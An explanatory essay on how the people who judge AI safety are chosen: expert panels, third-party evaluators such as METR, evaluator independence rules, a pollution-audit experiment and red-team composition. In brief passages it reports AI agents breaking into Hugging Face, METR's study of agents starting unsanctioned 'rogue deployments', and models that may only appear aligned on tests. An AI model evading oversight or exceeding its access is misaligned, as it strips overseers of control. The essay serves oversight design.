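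Experts disagreed more on some subjects than on others. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of ratings from the panel's mean. It was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The paper's abstract says that suicide and self-harm divided the experts most. Hallucinations were slightly higher in the detailed figures, at 0.602, but the six most disputed answers all concerned suicide or self-harm, where a developer most needs expert help.

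A study of three psychiatrists can show that qualified experts sometimes differ this much, which Jafari and colleagues call an existence proof. It can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, because only one participant held each. It also can't fully separate differences in outlook from inconsistent rating. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with their own ratings a month later, and people asked to explain their ratings afterwards may cite a principle when they were only following a habit. All three trained in the United States. Many of the scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers an ICC.

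Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start rating. Whoever appoints the panel can do this in interviews by giving each candidate a few disputed cases and asking for a score and a reason. The cases should come from more than one model, because the panel disagreed much more about boundaries when rating GPT-5's answers than when rating the other three models' answers.

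### How often OpenAI's clinicians agreed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them helped with OpenAI's mental health work by writing ideal answers, rating models or giving advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability.

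This looks much better than the psychiatrists' result, but the percentages don't correct for chance agreement. At 74% agreement, alpha is about 0.48 if the clinicians marked half the responses as desirable, and about 0.19 if they marked four-fifths. A yes-or-no question also hides differences that a five-point scale would reveal, such as the difference between a barely acceptable answer and an excellent one.

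In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health conversations, physicians decided for each case whether a model's answer met one particular criterion. OpenAI reported that physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians to a case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. That implies somewhat more agreement than OpenAI's range, so it is worth checking how published figures count agreement before comparing them. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would make about 35% of pairs disagree, which puts alpha a little under 0.4.

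Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the judgments came from. The criterion a physician was applying explained 15.8% of it, and the identity of the physician explained only 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. This seems to contradict the study of the three psychiatrists, in which A's average score was more than half a point above C's.

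The two results are compatible because the 2.4% covers only differences in general leniency. Two physicians who each pass 77% of answers are equally lenient, but they may pass different answers. This kind of disagreement falls into the remaining 81.8%, along with random variation. Replacing one HealthBench physician with another would therefore hardly change a model's total score, although it could well change the verdict on a single answer. Who is on the panel matters more when a few people score broad qualities such as "boundaries" than when many people apply narrow criteria to thousands of cases.

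On HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often on cases within their apparent specialty as on other cases. This is a weak test, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Giving a panel fuller case descriptions may therefore improve agreement more than choosing more specialised members, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

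Two later accounts from OpenAI don't give an agreement rate for their experts, so readers can't tell whether the experts were nearly unanimous or closely divided. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that specialists in fields such as forensic psychology and suicide prevention advised on how long a model should take earlier warning signs into account. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers written by other physicians, in a comparison of 3,500 responses. Using a separate panel was sensible because it meant that nobody graded their own work.

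### AI experts and superforecasters

With a mental health chatbot, the appointer at least knows which professions are relevant. When the question is whether AI could cause a catastrophe, people disagree even about that. AI researchers understand the technology, but they have no special record of predicting its effects on the world. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually good at predicting short-term events, mostly geopolitical ones, but few of them are AI specialists.

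The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought experts and superforecasters together between June and October 2022. It had 169 participants and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. For extinction from any cause, the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Structured debate hardly changed either group's forecasts. Someone appointing a panel to estimate the risk of extinction from AI would therefore get an answer about eight times higher from the experts than from the superforecasters.

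Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. On AI, however, both groups underestimated how fast language models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more. Superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that did happen an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts.

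The same pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. According to Todd, a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

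Some of the forecasts were far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

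Forecasters have gotten some things right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their one big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on jobs or economic output so far.

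### Can a track record pick good judges of safety?

In these results, AI experts predicted AI more accurately than superforecasters did. This is some reason to prefer AI experts for questions about what models will soon be able to do, but a much weaker reason to choose them to judge safety.

A good record in one area may not carry over to another. The superforecasters had predicted world events well, but they did worst on AI. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted mathematics scores may have no particular insight into whether an advanced model would deceive its developers.

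Nearly all of the recent AI questions also depended on whether progress would be fast, so a person who expected everything to go quickly would look highly skilled on a long list of questions after getting one thing right. If progress slowed, the same person could do badly on the next list. An appointer should count a record like this as a few tests, however many questions it contains.

Choosing panel members by track record alone could also undermine the rules on conflicts of interest. The leaders of AI companies did well in Todd's comparison, but few people would want them to decide whether their own products are safe.

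Many safety verdicts can't be scored against outcomes. No later event will show whether A or C was right about the need for an explicit AI disclaimer, because they disagree partly about what a good answer is. They also disagree about facts, such as whether the disclaimer makes users more likely to call a doctor, which a trial could settle without a panel. Where psychiatric judgments can be checked against outcomes, the record is discouraging. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

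A track record can still help assess the factual part of a candidate's safety judgment. An appointer could show candidates the test results for models released a year ago, with the names removed, and ask how likely each model was to produce a serious incident or fall to a new attack within six months of release. The answers are already known, so scoring takes minutes. Candidates who have followed the news may recognise some of the models, and 10 or 20 cases are too few to rank good judges precisely, but the exercise would at least identify people whose probabilities are badly off.

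### Four panels and how their members are chosen

The EU AI Act has some of the most detailed appointment rules. The European Commission chooses the members of a scientific panel, and in 2025 it invited applications for 60 places. Members must have expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and publish a declaration of interests. The Commission must also ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission must then consider the alert, but it decides whether to act.

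The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, now in its Summer 2026 edition, averages letter grades from a small group of invited reviewers, who grade each company in several areas. The companies have no say in choosing the reviewers, which protects the index from their influence. But the institute campaigns on AI risk, so a company can object that one side chose the reviewers. Averaging also hides disagreement among the reviewers, since a C could come from six Cs or from three As and three Fs. Anyone relying on the index should look for the individual grades before treating a C as the panel's view.

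OpenAI chose the eight members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it announced in October 2025. The council advises the company on how its products affect users' mental health, particularly young people's. Such a council can improve a product, because its members can discuss designs and raise problems before release. It offers outsiders less assurance, since the company chose the members and still makes the final decisions.

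The fourth panel was to have the most power. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research could end at the same time. The companies' announcement named no members and did not say who would choose them. AGI is also a very open-ended criterion. One computer scientist might require a system to do most paid work better than people do, and another might also require it to make original scientific discoveries. The choice of members could therefore largely decide the panel's verdict, on which a lot of money depended.

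The most useful comparison for an appointer is between the EU panel and the AGI panel. The EU has strict membership rules, but its panel can only issue warnings. The AGI panel's verdict would have had direct financial effects, yet the public knew nothing about its membership rules. It would be safer to require appointers to disclose more about a panel's members when its verdict is more binding.

### Ways to nominate members

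Whoever wanted the verdict or the advice chose the members of three of these four panels. This method is quick, and the appointer often knows the field. Its weakness is that the appointer can usually guess how candidates will judge. Jafari and colleagues chose their psychiatrists for variety, but a developer with a pass mark to meet could have chosen three properly qualified people who thought like A.

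In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member, and those two agree on a third. Each side's nominee is likely to favour that side, which leaves much of the decision to the third member. This method would suit a dispute like the one that OpenAI and Microsoft might have had over AGI, where the sides are known and can protect their own interests. It is harder to use for safety questions because the people most at risk are usually not a party to the dispute. Suicidal users, for example, would have no nominee unless the rules let a patients' organisation or a regulator name one for them.

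Choosing by lot from a list of qualified people prevents anyone from picking members for their views. Somebody still has to draw up the list, and a small draw can easily be lopsided. If psychiatrists were equally divided among the three outlooks, a random panel of three would include all three only 22% of the time, and its members would all share one outlook 11% of the time. Drawing one member at random from each outlook prevents lopsided panels, provided the appointer knows what the outlooks are and who holds each one.

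Nominating experts by track record also keeps the appointer's preferences from deciding who is chosen, but it works only where the experts' past judgments have been scored. Its best use is to screen candidates for the factual part of the job.

The methods can be combined. For its suicide panel, the company could publish the required qualifications and conflict rules, then ask a professional body, a crisis line and a patients' group to nominate ten people each. It could drop anyone with a conflict, ask the rest to score a few disputed cases, and draw the members by lot so that each main way of scoring is represented. This takes longer than recruiting three psychiatrists by phone. The extra time is worthwhile when the panel will decide whether a product goes on sale, but probably not when it is only commenting on a draft.

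### Who chooses the choosers?

A sceptic can object that none of this removes the appointer's influence. On this view, if the panel decides what "safe" means, whoever picks the panel decides it indirectly, and the panel only makes the appointer's standard look independent. A nominating committee only moves the problem, because someone has to pick the committee, and someone has to pick that person. A lottery doesn't help either, since someone has to decide who goes into the draw.

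The objection is right that the chain has to stop somewhere, but it matters where. The EU's panel traces back through the Commission to a law that elected representatives passed and can amend, while OpenAI's council traces back to OpenAI itself. Even someone who distrusts both bodies can see that voters and courts have some influence over the EU's panel and very little over OpenAI's council.

Influence often weakens from one step to the next, which is another problem with the objection. A company that picks three psychiatrists can choose people whose verdict it can predict, but it can predict much less if it only writes the qualifications for a pool of 30 from which other people then draw. It also has less reason and less ability to favour a particular outlook if it appoints the panel for a fixed term before it knows which model the panel will judge.

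Any competent panel will fail a chatbot that encourages a user to overdose. The choice of members matters more for answers that are not clearly good or bad, such as a kind and sensible reply in which the chatbot never mentions that it is an AI.

For those answers, an appointer can test how much the choice matters by having two bodies with different interests, such as the developer and a patients' group, each appoint a small panel to judge the same cases separately. If both panels pass the chatbot, the company can tell the sceptic that the verdict was the same whichever of the two bodies chose the panel. If the panels disagree, the sceptic has a point, and the company should publish both results and say who chose each panel.

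## Appointing outside evaluators for frontier models

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) are on track to lose control of their AI agents. The terms of the contract a developer signs with an evaluator can affect the verdict as much as the choice of evaluator does.

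### How developers appoint evaluators

Besides picking the evaluator, the developer usually grants access and decides which models and risks to cover. It often also has a say in what the evaluator publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. Evaluators typically worked under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested some models before release, but developers did not have to take part.

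The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm a safety claim, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. These are sensible reasons, but the company decides when they apply. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select.

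Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models. Commercial evaluators generally charge their clients.

In autumn 2026 developers began to embed evaluators, giving outsiders roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged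 that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should fund them.

### How the terms change an honest verdict

A developer can get a favourable verdict from honest evaluators by choosing among them. Suppose five competent organisations judge a borderline model independently, and each has an even chance of passing it. A developer that hires one at random gets a pass half the time. If it privately commissions all five and publishes only the most favourable report, it can publish a pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

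Payment mostly affects close calls, where an evaluator can defend either verdict and may lean towards the one that keeps a client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

An accurate report can mislead readers when the evaluation is narrow. A team hired to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons may correctly report that it provides little help. Readers may then assume the model is safe, even though nobody asked the team to test whether it can break into computer networks. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators mostly tested models and rarely examined how companies monitor them or make decisions about safety. A model that passes such tests can still be dangerous if the company ignores warnings from its own monitoring.

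Limited access can lead an evaluator to understate or overstate a model's danger. An evaluator with only a customer's access may see a model refuse to write malware and be unable to tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request. A model that has the skill could write malware for anyone who stole it and removed the filter. An evaluator who has not been shown the developer's safeguards may overstate the danger. More access does not guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

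METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best evidence on publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not yet make it hard to shut down.

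The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed this. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its results. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR flagged this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

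METR also explained that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the main one was unflattering. But an evaluator that did not need to be invited back might have produced a different report from the same facts by contesting more redactions and ranking the companies.

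Redactions mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is good practice. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check which interpretation is best, so they have to rely on METR's judgment, and another evaluator might have judged differently.

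### The dispute over evaluators' ties

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated the break-in. By mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk had called for embedding outside evaluators. They then had to agree on who the evaluators should be.

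*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too close to the top companies. Critics singled out people at METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. Critics also objected to ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see AI as a leading threat to humanity.

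METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

The reply about funding is accurate, but it does not address the critics' main complaints about personal ties and shared beliefs. The timing of the board appointment is a better defense of the investigation itself, since having a spouse on the board at the time would have been a clear conflict of interest. METR could address similar complaints in future by keeping people with such ties off the relevant assessment and naming the ties in its report. Its policy is already to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

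The two main charges also suggest opposite biases. One would expect closeness to the companies to make an evaluator lenient, and a strong fear of AI catastrophe to make it severe. Some critics also think METR is too soft. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. On this view, a developer should have to show that its model is safe, rather than outsiders having to find the danger.

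METR's record is somewhat better evidence that it is balanced than the attacks it receives from both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it also said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would have left out.

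Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. In a field this small, that would bar some of the people who know best where to look for problems. A sensible compromise is to have someone who has just left a company assess only other companies for a year or two, while briefing colleagues on the technical background.

The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients. Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Rival labs have the skills and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and few developers would show a rival their secrets.

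### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter, published on the same day as Curi's article, on how to make embedding credible. The forum is a network of third-party evaluators. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and more than 100 others signed. Their five conditions are:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. A frontier company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
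2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another and from those of the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and any redaction should be time-limited and protect only a few specified interests, such as security and privacy.
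4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of senior staff who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data.

These terms would have changed METR's spring report. The third would have made it harder to remove details without notice, and the second encourages evaluators to compare their view with the company's, as METR did in November. But the company still chooses the evaluator, so a developer could meet all five conditions and select organisations that it expects to be lenient. It could also pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings.

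The first condition also raises questions about Accenture, which helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Anyone relying on its verdicts should ask how much other business it does with Anthropic, and how much it earns from customers who need to believe that AI products are safe.

The letter offers AEF-1 as an example of how to write down such conditions. AEF-1 is the forum's standard and checklist for independent evaluations, dated December 2025 on Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. The letter cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so evaluators are largely applying rules that evaluators wrote. Professions often begin by writing their own rules, but their critics usually want someone outside the profession to check them.

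Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, has several gaps. By his account, its employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He also considers it too lax about family and friends, and says it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an evaluator with money from the charity of his father, who is also an investor in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

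The example is exaggerated, but a few extra lines in a conflict-of-interest form would catch most of what it describes. Bak-Coleman's other complaint is harder to fix. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to be lenient, whatever its staff have declared. METR's account of its spring report supports this complaint.

Under its own criteria, Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But any embedded evaluator depends on its host for access, so its operational independence can only be partial. A week after Anthropic published these criteria, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. The arrangement is weaker than it looks if, after a damaging report, Anthropic can end an evaluator's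 access without giving a reason.

### How much assurance a verdict gives

Two evaluators can both report that a company's safeguards work even if one has only read the company's documents and the other has tested the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. The level describes how much confidence an audit can justify, so a company could do badly in an audit with a high assurance level.

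AAL-1 reflects the best auditing practice at the end of 2025. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader examination of the company itself. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

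METR's embedded work seems to be moving towards AAL-2, although access alone would not be enough to reach it. The levels are useful because an appointer who uses them has to decide how much assurance to ask for. An AAL-1 verdict of "low risk" means roughly "low risk, if what the company told us is true". That may be enough for a business choosing a chatbot, but a regulator deciding whether a company may train a much more capable model needs a higher level.

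Staff at METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and other organisations that would benefit from demand for audits helped write the paper. That is no reason to reject the scale, but people outside the field should help decide which level each use requires.

### Rules on who may evaluate

Legislators have begun to require outside evaluation, but most let the developer choose the evaluator. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures that Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026.

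Illinois went furthest in requiring audits. Under its SB 315, frontier developers must arrange annual independent third-party audits. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results.

California focused on regulating auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for auditors. A registry can keep out unqualified firms once the state defines the qualifications, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm on the list.

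Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. As the Transparency Coalition describes these measures, none has a public body assign auditors to developers or pay the auditors from a common fund.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to test models that pose systemic risks and to have qualified independent external evaluators test them too. They don't need external evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. They are also exempt if they search early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified.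 The developer chooses the evaluator, and the Code creates no accreditation body and no common fund to pay evaluators.

The second exemption depends heavily on how "qualified" is defined. A developer that defines it narrowly may find nobody and proceed without an outside test, while one that defines it loosely can appoint almost anyone. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on the subject and published the European Commission report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Act also gives the Commission the stronger power to evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do the work, in which case the developer doesn't select its own examiner.

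Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, though Desai's firm has a stake in the answer because it sells AI assurance services.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists goes further by proposing a clearinghouse that would both accredit evaluators and fund them, which would change who pays them.

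### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on these choices comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

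They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new rules. The other factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent technical staff re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings soon after the audit.
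- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

The re-checks showed that, under the old system, auditors hired by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the re-checks found that 59% did.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditing firms that worked for factories in both groups at the same time also reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the terms of appointment caused the change, because it can't be explained by honest firms ending up in one group.

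The researchers later measured emissions at both groups of factories and found that pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new rules. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because they faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate figures.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if factories could still pay their assigned auditors, and re-checks alone might have failed if accurate auditors lost their clients.

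### What carries over to AI

The main lesson from Gujarat applies well to AI. The same firms gave different verdicts under different terms, so a developer's assurance that it has hired reputable people is not enough. But Gujarat's auditors often reported falsely, and nothing suggests that METR or its peers do. The main concern in AI is honest but biased judgment, and some of the Gujarat remedies work less well against that.

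Re-checks deter a slanted report only if they can expose it:

chance of a penalty = share of reports re-checked × chance that a re-check exposes the slant

Suppose an inspector re-checks one in five of an auditor's dust reports. If a second measurement exposes a false reading 90% of the time, an auditor who submits one has an 18% chance of a penalty. If an AI evaluator calls a risk "low" while privately leaning towards "moderate", a re-check might expose the slant only 5% of the time, because a second evaluator might reach either conclusion. At the same re-check rate, the chance of a penalty is then 1%.

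Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" implies more than the science can yet support.

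Some parts of an AI evaluation can be checked almost as directly as a dust measurement. A second team can re-run a set of attack prompts and compare the number that succeed with the first report. It can also check logs to see whether a safeguard was switched on, or whether the company completed the tests it had promised before release. An appointer should separate these tasks from the broad judgment of risk and apply the Gujarat rules to them in full, including pay for accuracy.

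Paying evaluators for accuracy would be a mistake for the broad judgment, because they would earn more by guessing what the checker will think. The second condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter is a better remedy. If several organisations judge the same evidence and publish where they disagree, readers can see how much the verdict depends on who gave it.

Random assignment is also harder in a small field. Suppose six organisations can assess loss-of-control risk and three of them have recent ties to the developer. The draw is then among the other three, and the developer may already know how each of them approaches an evaluation. Changing evaluators every year would lose the knowledge that embedding is meant to build. A public body could instead draw an evaluator for a fixed term of two or three years, and use money from a common fund to help new organisations qualify.

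METR's experience suggests a common fund would not be enough. METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, and it still found that its need for good relations with them shaped its decisions. Its most valuable resource is access, which a company can refuse to renew. Gujarat's factories could not turn auditors away, because the law required an audit. An AI evaluator would need a similar legal right of access, or at least a contract that the developer can't end early over a finding it dislikes.

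The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish factories. An accurate report on an AI model will have less effect if the developer alone decides how to respond. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if a company used a favourable report to reassure customers and courts but faced no consequences for an unfavourable one.

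Even before any law requires an outside evaluation, a developer can make one more credible by giving up some control by contract. It could ask a university or standards body to choose the evaluator from a published list, and pay the full fee into an account held by that body before work begins. It could also guarantee the evaluator access for the whole term and let it widen the scope if it finds something worrying. The contract should require the evaluator to publish a notice if either side ends the work early, and to mark every redaction with a reason. The developer could still protect its trade secrets, but it could not drop an unwelcome evaluation unnoticed.

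## Putting together a red team

Most evaluators judge evidence that someone else has collected. A red team collects its own by trying to make the system fail, so the choice of members affects both which failures the team looks for and which ones count. If no member thinks of a harm, the team won't test for it or include it in its verdict.

In late 2024, a tester in Singapore asked a chatbot to write a conversation between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester flagged the answer for repeating racial stereotypes about vice. Someone unfamiliar with those stereotypes might have missed the problem. The example comes from the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

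### How much each member adds

Suppose that member i of a team finds a given failure with probability p_i, independently of the other members. The team misses the failure only if every member misses it, so:

chance that the team finds the failure = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

The symbol Π means the terms for all members are multiplied together. If ten similar members each have a 2% chance of finding the failure, the team finds it about 18% of the time. Replacing one of them with a specialist who has a 50% chance raises this to about 58%. It would take about 43 of the original members to do as well.

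The formula overstates the chance that a team of similar people will find a failure, because they don't search independently. If ten engineers all try the same things, the team's chance may stay close to one engineer's 2%. The formula also covers only one failure at a time, and a specialist in biological weapons may add nothing to the search for racial stereotypes.

Coverage also affects how much a clean report is worth. Suppose an appointer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular failure exists. If a team with an 18% chance of finding it reports nothing, that probability falls only to 45%. If the team had a 58% chance of finding it, the probability would fall to 30%. Nobody knows a team's chances of finding a failure exactly, but a rough guess is enough to spot a harm that no member is likely to find.

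### How developers recruit

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Members can be individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms or entrants in public contests, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The ideal mix may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language.

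The company's staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they have seen the early results. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, misinformation and biased images mattered more. Ahmad and colleagues note that outside members can broaden the list once they start. But a company that has decided to test chemistry will mostly have invited chemists, who are unlikely to suggest testing for caste prejudice.

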